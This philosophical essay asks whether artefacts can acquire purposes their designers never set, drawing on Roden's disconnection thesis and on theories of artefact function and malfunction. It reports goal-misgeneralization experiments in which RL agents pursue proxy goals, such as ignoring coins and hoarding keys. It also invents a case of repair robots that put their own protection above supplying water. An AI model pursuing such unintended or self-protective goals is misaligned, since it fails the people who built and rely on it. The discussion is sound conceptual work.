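# How an artificial system could come to have purposes its designers did not set

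## The question and the terms it needs

An artefact's purpose ordinarily comes from the people who make and use it. A phone is for talking to someone far away because its makers built it for that and its owner uses it that way. Philosophers and engineers both ask whether an artefact could come to have a purpose of its own, one that neither its designers nor its users gave it. The question goes back at least to the early theory of self-correcting machines. In 1950 Arturo Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener held that a machine's goal could differ from what its designer intended, as the philosopher Matthew Tugby recounts in *Teleology* (2024). The philosopher David Roden makes a more contentious claim in *Disconnection at the Limit* (2018). He thinks that products of technology might one day act outside human society, with purposes no human set, because of some technological change in their powers.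 His claim raises several questions. What separates a machine with a purpose of its own from one that is merely broken or useless? Does a new purpose really need new powers? And can anyone tell whether a machine has its own purpose without first settling what an agent is?

A machine or program can stop doing what its makers wanted in different ways. An old phone lies in a drawer. A spreadsheet program crashes whenever somebody opens a large file. A program that learned to play the video game CoinRun runs past the coin its trainers wanted it to collect. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) describe this last program in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained it on levels where the coin always lay at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the program still got past the obstacles and reached the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin.

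The game agent seems to have a direction that the phone and the spreadsheet lack. Competence doesn't quite explain the difference, since the phone may be in perfect working order, yet nothing it does in the drawer tends towards any outcome. Even a spreadsheet that added up a column wrongly in the same way every time would only be reliable, because nothing in it would work to protect the wrong total if someone interfered. When the game agent meets an obstacle, it gets round it and carries on to the same wrong place. Describing this difference precisely requires a few terms.

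### Functions and goals

A **function** is what an artefact is for, as fixed by its design, its use or the history that produced it. A chair is for sitting on. The definition is loose on purpose, because philosophers disagree about what does the fixing. Tugby sorts their theories into three groups:

- Selectionist theories look to history. A thing has the function that explains why it is there, so a chair is for sitting on because people went on making chairs that were good to sit on.
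- Causal-role theories look to what a part contributes to some capacity of a larger system. The usual complaint is that they hand out functions too freely. Mist helps to produce rainbows, but no meteorologist would call that its function.
- Goal-contribution theories, which Tugby favours, add a restriction: the contribution has to be to a goal of some goal-directed system.

If the goal-contribution theory is right, a simple artefact gets its function from the goals of its user. A chair serves the goals of whoever sits in it and has none of its own. This also explains how an artefact can gain a new function without gaining a purpose of its own. Tugby borrows an example from the philosopher Christopher Boorse, in which a soldier's pocketbook stops a bullet. The book performs a protective function on that one occasion, although protecting soldiers is not what pocketbooks are for. Likewise, an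 old phone used to prop up a table leg has a new function, but the goal it serves is still its owner's.

**Malfunction** is failure to perform a function that the thing still has, as when a kettle no longer heats water. **Function loss** is ceasing to have the function at all, as when a working phone is thrown away. The difference is about what the thing ought to do. Neither a badly diseased heart nor a wooden spoon can pump blood, but only the heart is defective, because (on Boorse's account) it belongs to a type whose members normally pump blood. The boundary is not always sharp. A working phone left in a drawer is still for making calls if we go by its design, but is no longer for anything if we go by its use. We can leave this unsettled, since the phone has not begun to pursue something else on either reading.

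A **goal** is an end towards which a whole system's behaviour is directed, so that the behaviour changes when the way to that end changes. A cat that wants to get into the kitchen will try the window if it finds the door shut. Something can have a function without having a goal. Tugby points out that coat pegs and fridge magnets have functions but are too simple for goal-directed behaviour. He also notes that a system's goal may not contribute to any further system's goal, in which case it is not a function of anything. It is therefore conceptually possible for a machine to have a goal that serves nobody.

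An **independent purpose** is a goal that neither designers nor users set and that is not merely a step towards one they set. Most everyday examples involve animals. A farmer gets a dog to guard the yard, for instance, and the dog slips out at night to hunt rabbits. The farmer did not give the dog that goal, and hunting rabbits does not help it guard the yard.

### Three senses of a goal nobody set

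"The designers never gave it that goal" can mean quite different things, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

Sometimes it means that the system added **a step on the way to a set goal**. A passenger asks a taxi driver for the airport and the driver stops for petrol. The passenger didn't ask for petrol, but if the trip were cancelled, the driver would lose the reason for stopping. A rough test is therefore whether the supposed new goal survives when the set goal is taken away. However, something useful only as a means can come to steer behaviour as if it were an end. In another of the games that Langosco and colleagues built, the agent earned its reward only by opening chests, for which it needed keys. When they supplied twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, though the extra keys were of no use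 to it.

The system may instead have **a wrong version of the intended goal**. For example, a school wants its pupils to learn French, but a pupil learns to pass French exams. The CoinRun agent is another example. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the intended objective, which the designers rewarded, from the behavioural objective, which the agent's behaviour appears to serve. The two led to the same behaviour in training but to different behaviour afterwards. Nobody wanted the agent to run to the end of the level, but the designers' choice of training levels largely explains why it does. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a follow-up that reproduced the result, varied the coin's position more widely during training and produced an agent that coped with coins in new places.

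The remaining sense, which is much stronger, is **an end that comes from no one's intention**, not even as a distortion of something somebody wanted. Clear examples among artefacts are hard to find. Roden, whose thesis concerns beings that might have such ends, says there are none yet.

The definition of an independent purpose excludes the petrol stop and admits the end with no source. The wrong version is harder to classify. It meets the definition, because the designers did not set it and it is no longer a step towards what they did set. But it is also a botched copy of their goal, and somebody might reasonably refuse to call that independent. An analogy from Langosco and colleagues makes this difficulty harder to dismiss. Evolution optimises for genetic fitness, yet humans tend to care more about food or love than about having as many descendants as possible. This seems to have the same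 structure as the game agent's mistake, in which a process selects for one thing and produces something that pursues a stand-in. But evolution had no intention that could be distorted, and few people would deny that their love for their children is a purpose of their own. So the line between a wrong version and an end with no source may depend entirely on whether somebody intended the process to produce a particular goal, and need not correspond to any difference inside the system.

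### Powers

A **power** is something a system is able to do. Philosophers also speak of dispositions, capacities and abilities, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) treats these words as roughly the same in meaning. A thing can have a power that it never exercises. For example, a glass is fragile even if it never breaks.

An **intrinsic power** depends only on the system's own make-up, as the glass's fragility seems to. A **relational power** also depends on the surroundings. For example, a key loses its power to open the front door if a locksmith changes the lock, even though the key itself stays the same. Some philosophers, including David Lewis, have held that all dispositions are intrinsic. On their view, a glass in protective packing is still disposed to break when struck, and the packing only prevents it from breaking. The alternative is that the packing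 removes the disposition, so the surroundings help to determine what the glass can do.

The distinction between intrinsic and relational powers matters for any claim that new purposes need new powers. When a program is connected to the internet, it can do things it could not do before, even though its code has not changed. Someone who counts relational powers will say that its powers grew, while someone who counts only intrinsic ones will say that it always had these powers but lacked the opportunity to use them. If every change of circumstances counts as a change of powers, the claim is very easy to satisfy and therefore uninformative.

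### Agency

A **theory of agency** is an account of what makes something an agent, rather than a thing that merely has effects, like rain that floods a cellar. In a stock philosophical example, a person turns on the light and so alerts a burglar she didn't know was there. The standard explanation is that her intention to turn on the light makes this an action, so alerting the burglar is also something she did, though unintentionally.

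The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* defines an agent, in general terms, as a being with the capacity to act. Theories differ over what that capacity requires. On the standard theory, an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions must cause its movements in the right way. Barandiaran and colleagues give a more permissive account that requires no mental states. On their account, a bacterium is an agent because it regulates its interactions with its environment and maintains itself through its metabolism.

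Apply these to the game agent and the verdicts scatter. Daniel Dennett's instrumentalist view makes the question one of prediction, so if treating the program as wanting to reach the end of the level predicts its play well, there is no obvious obstacle to calling it an agent. A realist about mental states will want to know whether anything inside the program actually represents that end. For Barandiaran and colleagues the answer is no, because the program has no metabolism, and so a bacterium passes where a skilful machine fails. (In machine learning "agent" is simply the usual word for a program that takes actions, and settles nothing.)

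Roden cannot avoid this dispute entirely, because he restricts his thesis to agents so that ruins and discarded phones do not count as having broken away from humanity. But some comparisons may not need a full theory of agency. Even if we are undecided about bacteria, we can see that the phone in the drawer is not directed at anything and that the game agent adjusts its behaviour to get around obstacles.

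### What makes a purpose independent, and how anyone could tell

These are separate questions, and a good answer to one can easily be mistaken for an answer to the other. Tugby recalls nights when his baby son probably cried and nobody woke. The baby might have been crying for milk, play or a cuddle, but no one came, so his behaviour never reached an end that would have shown which. Still, one would expect there to be a fact about which one he wanted. Tugby concludes that patterns of behaviour may well be evidence of a goal but are not what having a goal consists in. Theorists who define goals by behaviour deny this, and the example is a serious problem for them. If the behaviour fits several goals equally well, they have nothing else to determine which goal the baby had.

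The same problem arises with machines. Langosco and colleagues acknowledged that their agent might have been heading for the tall wall at the end of the level rather than simply moving right, and their further experiments supported "move right". Such testing can narrow down *which* goal a system has.

A system's behaviour cannot show by itself that its goal is independent. Two copies of the CoinRun agent could make identical moves even though one came from a team that wanted a coin collector and the other from a team that wanted a program to run to the end of the level. Only the first would have a goal its designers did not set, and watching the copies play would not reveal which one it was, because the difference lies in their history. An observer needs records of what the designers wanted and rewarded, as well as tests of what the system does. Roden is more pessimistic, and concedes that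 his thesis supplies no criteria for determining when a break from human purposes has occurred. That is a serious gap in a thesis meant to be about real events, but lacking a way to detect such breaks does not by itself show that there are none.

### Five questions to put to any case

The farmer's dog is a convenient trial, since nobody doubts that a dog has ends.

1. **Who set the system's purpose?** The farmer did, if "purpose" means the function of guarding. Nobody gave the dog its interest in rabbits. With an artefact the designers and the users may also have set different purposes, and then it matters whose purpose has gone unserved.
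2. **What became of that purpose?** A dog that sleeps through a burglary is malfunctioning as a guard. Once the farmer gives up and keeps it as a pet, it has lost the function.
3. **Does the system now pursue another end?** The dog does, though it may have had that end all along. For an artefact one also has to ask whether the apparent new end is only a step, or a wrong version of the old one.
4. **Did its powers change, and when?** The dog could always run and hunt. Perhaps a hole in the fence gave it a relational power that it had lacked. The timing matters because a power acquired after the new end appeared cannot be what brought that end about.
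5. **Does it still depend on people to keep going?** At first the dog comes home to be fed; after a year in the woods it may not need to. Roden treats a robot as part of the human world so long as it depends on its human-related functions to exist. Dependence and purpose can vary separately, though. A house cat relies on its owner for every meal and has plenty of ends of its own, while a solar-powered buoy may go years without a visit from anyone and have no goal at all.

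## The thesis that independent purposes require new powers

The house cat and the solar-powered buoy suggest that needing people and having ends of one's own are separate matters. David Roden's disconnection thesis ties them together, because he designed it to explain what would have to happen for our descendants to stop being human. The computer scientist Vernor Vinge had argued in 1993 that a technology for making minds cleverer than ours could end human dominance of the planet, since those minds could make cleverer ones still. *The Disconnection Thesis* (Roden 2013) defends the weaker claim that descendants of present-day humans could cease to be human through a history of technical alteration, with or without an intelligence explosion. Roden calls this view speculative posthumanism. A post on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies contrasts it with transhumanism,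 the view that people should use technology to overcome human limits. Speculative posthumanists don't claim that the successors would be better than us.

Roden regards humanity much as some philosophers regard a species, as one large scattered individual with organisms as its parts. Ceasing to be human then means losing a relation to the whole, a little like a province that stops belonging to a country but may keep its hills, its people and its language. Roden prefers not to explain it as the loss of a property that all humans must have, such as reason or language, because such properties seem to play no role in our best scientific explanations of how living things, technologies and societies arose.

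### The Wide Human

Roden calls this whole the **Wide Human**. It includes people and their tools, languages, institutions and domestic animals. He defines it this broadly because the dependence runs both ways. Cities and financial markets need people much as an animal needs its vital organs, and people need technology and culture for much of what sets them apart. For example, people multiply large numbers using learned routines and a numeral system that earlier generations worked out, not just an innate number sense. Technology has even affected our bodies, if the researchers he cites are right that dairy farming favoured the genes that let adults digest milk.

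Something belongs to the Wide Human exactly as long as it depends on the whole to keep functioning and contributes, to some degree, to what the whole does. A toothbrush and a pet pig both meet these requirements. The sun contributes to nearly everything people do but would shine without them, so it is not a member. Roden reasons similarly about functions in *Posthuman Life* (2014), as Nemura reports in *ポストヒューマン状況に立ち現れた＜倫理＞*, a Japanese study of the book's ethics. A green plant needs sunlight for photosynthesis, but the sun's nuclear reactions are not among the plant's functions, because they do not depend on the plant.

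Membership requires both contributing and depending, so a thing can leave by ceasing to do either. A ship stops contributing when it sinks, and a machine would stop depending if it could find its own energy and make its own spare parts. Both fail the membership condition, but only the machine seems to be starting a life of its own. Much of what follows concerns how to avoid counting the sunken ship as independent too.

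### Descent without birth

If posthumans are to be our descendants, descent cannot require birth. They might come from engineered embryos, from copied minds, or from AI systems that design other AI systems. Roden therefore gives a recursive definition, which fixes a first generation and then supplies a rule for getting from any generation to the next:

- Anything that a part of the Wide Human brings about by a technically mediated process is a *wide human descendant*. The part may be biological, technological or a mixture.
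- Anything that a wide human descendant brings about by such a process is a wide human descendant too.

Suppose that engineers build a robot factory, and that the factory builds a second one without their help. The first factory is a wide human descendant by the starting rule, and the second is one by the recursive rule. So is the ten-thousandth, however little it resembles anything an engineer designed. Descent in this sense is a very weak condition that even a slice of toast satisfies, so a further definition is needed to pick out the descendants that have broken away. A wide human descendant is posthuman if and only if technical alteration has taken it out of the Wide Human, or it descends from something that left in that way. Roden calls leaving in that way **disconnection**.

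Oddly, the part about descending from a leaver would make the ten-thousandth factory posthuman even if it came back and started making cars for us, though it might then depend on people and contribute to their lives as much as any other factory. Roden's 2018 wording avoids this by defining a posthuman as something that came from the Wide Human, directly or through its ancestors, and *now* acts outside it.

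### From strangeness to separation

In *Speculative Posthumanism and The Disconnection Thesis*, an abstract for the same volume as the chapter, Roden used the name "disconnection thesis" for the possibility that humans could not understand posthuman lives or could not compare their value with that of our own. The name did not yet refer to leaving anything. He then considered the objection that calling certain minds closed to us seems to presuppose a fixed human way of thinking, when people might extend their thinking with technology until they could understand those minds. He answered by treating the break as a historical event in which some descendants split off and form systems of their own. A failure of understanding might cause such a split, but so might something nobody has thought of.

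By the time of the chapter, the splitting off had become the thesis itself. Roden writes there of parts of the Wide Human going "feral", by which he means that they acquire the capacity for "independent functioning and replication" outside the human network. One of his examples involves altered people rather than machines. Suppose that some of our descendants came to think and communicate in a rich medium without sentences. They might be unable to take part in our society, and we might be unable to take part in theirs. The two groups would drift apart, perhaps slowly and incompletely, with a few individuals still able to hold a conversation across the gap. What separates them is a mismatch, so neither group's make-up is enough to explain the break. (A deaf community and a hearing one can be cut off from each other in a milder way, and nobody would look for the cause in only one of them.)

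In the chapter, Roden does not define agency or make it a condition of disconnecting. *Posthuman Life* keeps the chapter's two-part definition, which *The King of Weird Futures*, a review on the blog Utopia or Dystopia, quotes in full. But in the book Roden adds that only agents can disconnect, and he gives an undemanding account of what an agent is. The 2018 paper repeats this restriction and gives purposes more prominence than the chapter did.

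### What the restriction to agents gains and costs

How much Roden needs the restriction to exclude ruins and discarded phones depends on which formulation we start from. A working phone in a drawer is not a problem for the chapter's definition, since nobody altered it, but some things that people did alter are. When a breaker's yard strips out a ship's engines and leaves the hulk to rust on a beach, technical alteration has taken the ship out of the Wide Human, so the hulk counts as posthuman under the two-part definition, read literally.

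The chapter provides a basis for an answer, because a hulk neither functions independently nor replicates. But requiring replication would also exclude a robot that kept itself going for a thousand years and never made another robot. Requiring agency instead would include the robot, provided that it is an agent, and still exclude the hulk. The table applies each formulation to these two cases and to a pig that escapes from a farm and lives wild.

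| Formulation | Stripped hulk | Escaped pig | Self-sufficient robot that cannot copy itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapter: technical alteration has taken it out of the Wide Human | posthuman | not posthuman | posthuman |
| Chapter, with the capacity for independent functioning and replication added | not posthuman | not posthuman | not posthuman |
| *Posthuman Life*: the chapter's definition, for agents only | not posthuman | not posthuman | posthuman, if it is an agent |
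| 2018, short wording: it came from the Wide Human and now acts outside it | not posthuman | posthuman, if it is an agent | posthuman, if it is an agent |

The pig is a problem only for the short wording of the thesis, and I doubt many readers would hold it against the thesis itself. Roden introduces disconnection in the same paper as something technological, so he plainly does not mean to include livestock. The pig is still useful because, as far as the thesis goes, it differs from a runaway robot only in that no technical change got it out. It belonged to the Wide Human, it now lives outside, and nobody on the farm set it the task of digging up acorns.

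The main drawback of the restriction is that it turns disagreements about agency into disagreements about disconnection. Roden discusses the philosopher Daryl Wennemann, who holds that true agency is personhood and that a person must be answerable to reasons. If Wennemann is right, posthuman agents will have to be social beings, and arguably speakers of a language, however strange their bodies. Roden calls views of this kind "bounded". His own "unbounded" account requires only a self-maintaining system with some functional autonomy. Functional autonomy is his measure of how far a system can use its surroundings to keep going while becoming useful to other things. A silent robot that looks after itself in the desert is an agent by Roden's standard but not by Wennemann's. The two could agree about everything the robot does and still disagree about whether a disconnection had taken place. Under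 the chapter's test, an observer could at least check whether the robot kept running and made more robots.

Solving the problem by stipulation is also unsatisfying, because agreeing not to count the hulk doesn't explain how it differs from the robot. That explanation has to come from a theory of agency, which is the thing in dispute.

The reviewer of *Posthuman Life* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews observes that Roden's account of agency does not rely on human psychology, so that even non-living things could be agents. The reviewer would have liked more on the difference between an agent and a *moral* agent, since posthumans could be agents without being moral agents. It also seems possible to be an agent in Roden's sense without having a purpose of one's own. A system that only keeps itself running may satisfy his account, even if its makers built it to do that.

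### Two claims in one sentence

The 2018 paper contains the formulation that matters most for machines with purposes of their own. Roden offers it as a plausible condition on any event that makes something posthuman. The resulting beings "could acquire purposes not set by humans", and this autonomy is "due to some technological alteration in their powers". That is two claims, and they need separate support:

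- **The purpose claim**: the system can come to have purposes that no human set.
- **The powers claim**: it can do so because technology has altered its powers.

Roden's powers claim describes what an event would have to be like to produce posthumans. It leaves open whether an artefact could get a purpose of its own without a change in its powers. If somebody found an artefact that did, he could reply that the case is interesting but is not a disconnection. The stronger claim, that independent purposes always need new powers, is still the one worth testing because it would help us decide where to look. If it were true, a machine whose powers had not changed could not have acquired an independent purpose.

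An "alteration" need not be an increase in capacity. People who came to think without sentences would lose one capacity and gain another, and Roden avoids the word "enhancement" so as to include such cases. He thinks beings with less than human capacities are unlikely ever to disconnect, but he does not rule it out.

#### Reasons for the purpose claim

Part of the support is an argument from precedent. Natural selection has produced new forms of life before, including humans, and Roden sees nothing special about the present that would prevent technology from contributing to something comparably new. This is reasonable, but it supports only novelty in general. A new form of life could be very odd without having a purpose in the relevant sense.

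The account of functions in *Posthuman Life* comes closer. As Nemura reports it, a self-maintaining system has functions because its processes depend on one another and the system needs them to keep existing. Nobody has to intend these functions, which can arise gradually from undirected processes. So an artefact could come to have parts that serve the artefact itself, as a heart serves an animal.

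A machine full of parts that serve it might still have no goal. Roden's minimal agent may well have one, since it has to cope with its surroundings to survive. But that goal would be survival, and we would still have to ask whether somebody gave it to the agent.

#### Reasons for the powers claim

One reason for the powers claim is that Roden's subject is technology, specifically futures that people make and that do not include them. The technical clause limits his definition to that subject and so excludes the escaped pig. That is a good reason to define a term this way, but it doesn't support the general claim that independent purposes require new powers. The pig counts against that claim, if we accept evidence from animals, because it could already root for acorns and breed, and lacked only a gap in the hedge to escape through.

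A more substantial reason is that machines cannot yet manage by themselves. Roden remarks in the chapter that the artificial intelligence of the time was incapable of an independent career, because people had to build and maintain it and other human artefacts had to power it. Somebody or something must change what such a system can do before it can leave. I think this is right about leaving, because people still build the chips and run the power stations, so a program with no one to look after it would not last long.

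But the remark concerns what a system needs in order to survive without people, and a system can have an end that nobody set long before it can do that. The CoinRun agent ran past the coin on a computer that people had built and paid for. The house cat also has purposes of its own while depending on people for food. The remark is therefore good support for the claim that independent existence requires new powers, but rather weak support for the thesis that independent purposes do.

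This distinction strengthens an objection in *The King of Weird Futures*, the blog review mentioned above. Its reviewer doubts that the strangest changes will come from something that has split off. Island species diverge quickly from their mainland relatives because they are isolated, but modern technology develops everywhere at once, and the Wide Human has far more leverage than any enclave. Something disruptive therefore seems more likely to emerge inside it. Roden can answer part of this, because he is defining what a posthuman would be and leaves open how different from us it would be. But suppose a system inside the Wide Human came to pursue its own ends while people still supplied its electricity and it still did some useful work for them. It would meet the membership condition, so by the chapter's definition no disconnection would have occurred, although most of us would think something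 important had happened.

One more argument makes the powers claim almost impossible to deny. Roden treats functional autonomy as a power to affect things and be affected by them. Arthritis reduces this power, and learning a skill increases it. If a system's independence just is its functional autonomy, then by definition it cannot become more independent without a change in its powers. Neither of the two reviews discusses whether new purposes require new powers, so we need an example to show why the question matters.

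### A plant that outlives its makers

In an invented example, engineers on a remote island build a plant that turns seawater into drinking water. It runs on solar panels, and its controller keeps the town's reservoir full. Robots replace worn parts, and a workshop melts them down to make new ones. For twenty years the islanders drink the water and nobody needs to touch the machinery. Then an epidemic kills everyone on the island, and the plant, which no one elsewhere remembers, keeps filling the reservoir.

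The day after the last islander dies, the system has the same panels, robots and program as it had the day before, so its intrinsic powers have not changed. Its relation to people has changed, because it no longer supplies anyone and nobody is left to switch it off.

It is hard to say when this plant left the Wide Human, because the definitions give different answers. A strict reading of the membership condition excludes the plant from the day the engineers finished it, because it did not depend on people after that, even while a town was drinking its water. Roden also writes in the chapter that disconnection requires only that a part become *capable* of an independent career, which points to the same day, though a strict reader would add that the plant cannot replicate. The 2018 wording, however, requires the plant to act outside the Wide Human, and it began to do that only when the islanders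 died.

#### Does "power" include relational powers?

On the view that only intrinsic powers count, the epidemic changed none of the plant's powers. If the plant still acquired a purpose of its own, then independent purposes do not require new powers.

Someone who counts relational powers will say that the plant's powers did change, because it used to be able to quench people's thirst and now it can't. But Roden's wording requires a *technological* alteration, and it was a disease that altered the plant's relation to people. In a variant of the story, the islanders survive but move to the mainland, from which they control the plant by cable, and one day a contractor cuts the cable and reroutes it to something else. The inside of the plant is again exactly as it was, but a technical change has altered its relation to people, in particular by making it able to run without interference from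 them. Whether this counts as the technological alteration that the powers claim requires depends on whether relational powers count.

Roden seems to count powers that a thing gains from new surroundings as new powers, even if the thing itself has not changed. He says in the chapter that leaving the Wide Human implies nothing about a thing's intrinsic properties. He adopts the philosopher Manuel DeLanda's term "assemblage" for a whole that has powers none of its parts has alone and whose parts can exist apart from it. According to Nemura, *Posthuman Life* describes disconnection as an event that arises when assemblages meet and a wholly new environment brings out latent tendencies, rather than as an unexpected change in the properties of the components. Roden also discusses viruses, which are inert packets of genetic material until they meet a cell whose machinery they can use. A virus particle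 does not have to change before it meets the cell to be able to do things afterwards that it could not do alone.

This reading needs a limit, because otherwise nearly any change of circumstances would satisfy the powers claim. A sensible compromise would be to count a relational change only when a technical change produced it. The powers claim would then cover the cut cable but not the epidemic or the gap in the hedge. This version still has some content, but it no longer describes what a machine must be like inside to have independent purposes, so an engineer could not apply it by inspecting only the machine.

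#### What if the power was there from the start?

A defender of the powers claim might say that the plant's independence is due to a technological alteration after all, one that happened twenty years earlier, when the engineers gave it solar panels and repair robots. Without them, the plant would have stopped running within a year or two of the epidemic.

This fits Roden's remark in the chapter that, once somebody has built a technology with the potential to cause a disconnection, the Wide Human could already be on the brink of one. The power comes first, and the break may follow later. But "due to" could refer either to the repair robots, which enabled the plant to carry on alone, or to the epidemic, which left it alone. If an old enabling power is enough, nothing about the plant need be new when it becomes independent, and anyone watching for a jump in its abilities would have seen none.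 On that reading, the claim is also close to a truism, since nothing carries on without people unless it has the ability to do so.

#### Is running on a new purpose?

I don't think the plant has acquired a purpose of its own, though we have so far allowed that it might have. Its controller steers towards a full reservoir, and the engineers set that goal. Their deaths don't make the goal the plant's own, just as a soldier in the jungle doesn't acquire a private war because nobody has told him that the war is over. The plant still has the purpose they gave it, although that purpose no longer has any beneficiaries.

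Running without people has not given the plant an independent purpose, even though the repairs continue when nobody uses the water. The repairs were always a step towards supplying water, and whether they could have become an end in their own right depends on how the engineers designed the system. If the robots start work only when the output of water falls, the repairs are only a means of keeping the reservoir supplied. If the engineers programmed the robots to keep every machine in working order regardless of output, the robots would go on mending things even after the sea had dried up, but the engineers would have set that goal too. The original story is therefore no counterexample to the powers claim, because the plant never satisfied the purpose claim.

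The example works better if the plant goes wrong. Thirty years after the epidemic, a particle from space damages the memory in which the robots store their priorities, and they start to put their own protection before everything else. They take the pumps apart for spare parts, and when one pump is hard to reach, they find a way to it from behind. The reservoir runs dry. The robots now seem to have a purpose that nobody set, and it can hardly be a step towards the old one, since it has ruined the water supply. Yet they have gained no new abilities. They were always able to take pumps apart, but their new priorities have given them a reason to.

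A defender can still insist that the robots' powers have changed, because the robots are now disposed to strip pumps and previously were not. We have so far treated dispositions and abilities alike, but here the robots have gained a disposition without gaining an ability. To have a goal is, at least in part, to be disposed to adjust one's behaviour in its favour. If a new disposition counts as a new power, then every new goal brings a new power, and the claim is true but adds nothing to the definition of a goal. The robots are a counterexample to the general claim if a power is instead something a system is able to do, though they are not a counterexample to Roden's narrower condition on becoming posthuman.

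The robots do not refute the more modest claim that a system cannot have some purposes until it gains a particular ability. A machine with no grasp of money could not set out to get rich, and one that cannot tell people apart could not set out to harm a particular person. New powers may therefore widen the range of purposes a system could have, even if it needs none of them to exchange one purpose within its range for another.

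## Discarded phones and faulty software

The robots that took the island's pumps apart had gone wrong, and they had also begun to steer towards something. Most artefacts that go wrong don't steer towards anything. Suppose an office owns three identical desk telephones. When the staff switch to mobiles, somebody throws one phone away, although it still works. Another stays in use at reception until it loses its dial tone. The caretaker uses the third to prop open the post room door.

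None of the phones carries calls any more, but only the one at reception is faulty. Roden restricts his thesis to agents, so it doesn't cover the phones or settle what has happened to their functions. The answer depends on where an artefact's function comes from.

### Where a phone gets its function

On the most familiar view, an artefact's function comes from its designer's intention. The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker defends a view of this kind in *The Metaphysics of Malfunction*, a paper in the journal issue *Artefacts in Analytic Metaphysics*, edited by Houkes and Vermaas (2009). Baker holds that a telephone is essentially a telephone, and that being a telephone includes having an intended function. On this view, a phone thrown in a skip keeps its function even though nobody uses it, and a phone used as a doorstop is still for making calls.

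Under Baker's fairly strict test, an artefact malfunctions when a competent person tries to use it for its intended function, in the conditions its designers planned for, and it fails to do something physically possible. A car with an empty tank is not malfunctioning, and neither is a computer that a two-year-old cannot operate. An amulet that does no harm to its owner's enemies is not malfunctioning either, because no amulet could harm them. The reception phone meets the test whenever the receptionist picks it up.

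In *Malfunctioning Artifacts*, Toyoshima and Jansen use Jansen's distinction between having a malfunction and malfunctioning. A car whose ignition plug is soaked in fuel *has a malfunction* even while it sits in the garage, but it *is malfunctioning* only when somebody turns the key and it fails to start. The reception phone likewise has a malfunction all night, even at three in the morning, when nobody is trying to ring anyone.

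Design-based accounts easily explain how a thing can fail, because its intended function stays the same whatever it does. It is more difficult for them to explain the phone's function as a doorstop, because the caretaker chose it for its weight and it holds the door well, but its designers never intended that use. Some philosophers therefore recognise use functions as well as design functions. A screwdriver has the design function of turning screws, and it also has the use function of opening tins when somebody levers open a tin of paint with it.

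Houkes and Vermaas treat using and designing artefacts as kinds of action, and ask when somebody is justified in ascribing a function to an artefact. Their central notion is the use plan, a series of steps that a person expects will achieve a goal with the artefact's help. To make a call, for instance, you lift the receiver, wait for the tone and dial. Designers work out such plans and pass them on, often in a manual, but users can also make up their own, as the caretaker did.

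A phone can then have different functions relative to different plans. The phone in the skip keeps its function relative to the plan in the manual, though nobody is carrying it out. The receptionist has a sound plan and good reason to expect it to work, so the fault is in the phone, not in how she uses it. The phone in the post room is for holding the door, relative to the caretaker's plan.

Suppose someone uses a discarded phone as a doorstop, but it is too light and the door pushes it across the floor. Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014) argue in *On malfunctioning software* that a telephone that makes a bad doorstop is not a defective doorstop, because it is only something a person is using as one. Toyoshima and Jansen reach the opposite verdict about a pebble used as a paperweight. If a strong gust blows the paper away, they hold that the pebble is malfunctioning, because somebody intended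 it to keep the paper in place. They do require that the pebble was already able to hold paper down, so a pebble does not malfunction when it fails to do something it was never able to do.

Both verdicts imply that a thing can keep its function even when it fails to perform it. If the phone were a doorstop only while it was holding the door, it could never fail as a doorstop, because it would stop being one as soon as it slipped.

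The same problem affects the view that a thing's function is its present contribution to a larger system. The doorstop helps the post room run, and the phone in the skip contributes nothing. But the reception phone contributes nothing either, so it seems to have no function to fail at. Dong and Piccinini describe this difficulty for organs in *Rethinking Biological Functions* and report the philosopher Brandon Conley's solution. He holds that a part malfunctions when it fails to play the role that similar parts play in similar systems. Reception phones in other offices carry calls, so on his account this one is defective.

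Dong and Piccinini count only regular contributions to an organism's goals as functions, which rules out lucky accidents. They imagine someone whose headache sends him to the pharmacy just before a bomb destroys his office. The headache saved his life, but saving people from bombs is not a function of headaches. If we extend this restriction to artefacts, a phone that holds the door every day has the function of doing so, but tripping a burglar once does not give a phone the function of tripping burglars.

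These accounts disagree about which phones have lost a function and which have gained one, but on all of them the answer turns on people's intentions, plans or activities. None of them gives the doorstop an end of its own. If somebody kicks it away from the door, it stays where it lands. (Functions that arise through selection, without anyone's intention, are another matter.)

### Is a broken phone still a phone?

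The reception phone is naturally described as a broken phone, but that description alone doesn't show that it is a phone, since a toy phone is not a phone. In *A new logic of technical malfunction*, Jespersen and Carrara (2013) ask whether a malfunctioning artifact, such as a corkscrew that cannot uncork bottles, is still an artifact of its kind. The corkscrew is still a corkscrew if "malfunctioning" is *subsective*, like "red" in "red corkscrew", but not if the word is *privative*, like "fake" in "fake diamond".

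Toyoshima and Jansen suspect that the answer depends largely on how we define the word for the artefact. For example, whether a smartphone that cannot make calls is still a smartphone depends partly on whether a smartphone is by definition a kind of telephone. Baker takes the subsective side, at least for ordinary damage. She thinks a rubber-headed hammer is still a hammer after the rubber has crumbled and left it useless, because something with an intended function remains. She concedes that no sharp line separates a broken hammer from something that is no longer a hammer, and concludes that the world itself is vague in places.

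The privative reading makes malfunction look a lot like function loss. If the reception phone is no longer a phone, we can hardly call it defective for not doing what phones do, though we can still say that it is no longer what the office bought. An object also doesn't gain a purpose of its own by ceasing to be one kind of thing. For example, a corkscrew that no longer counts as a corkscrew is only bent metal, with no new purpose.

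### Why software might be unable to malfunction

Floridi and colleagues argue that software cannot malfunction in the way that artefacts such as phones and corkscrews can, because a program has no parts that could wear out or bend, and every copy contains the same instructions. Their argument requires two distinctions.

They distinguish an artefact **type**, such as a model of car, from its **tokens**, the individual cars. They also divide malfunction into two kinds:

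- **Dysfunction** occurs when a token is less reliable or less effective than one can justifiably expect for its type. A starter motor with a few missing teeth is unreliable, because it fails whenever the gap lines up with the flywheel. A cracked windscreen wiper that leaves streaks is ineffective.
- **Misfunction** occurs when an artefact can do its job but its normal use also has some harmful and avoidable side effect. One example is a film camera that takes good pictures and gets hot enough to burn the photographer.

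Only dysfunction is malfunction in the sense used so far, because the hot camera still performs its function. Floridi and colleagues treat safety as a constraint on how the camera should do its job rather than as part of the job. One could instead define the function as taking pictures *without burning anyone*, which would make the hot camera dysfunctional, but they reply that the list of harms to exclude would never end.

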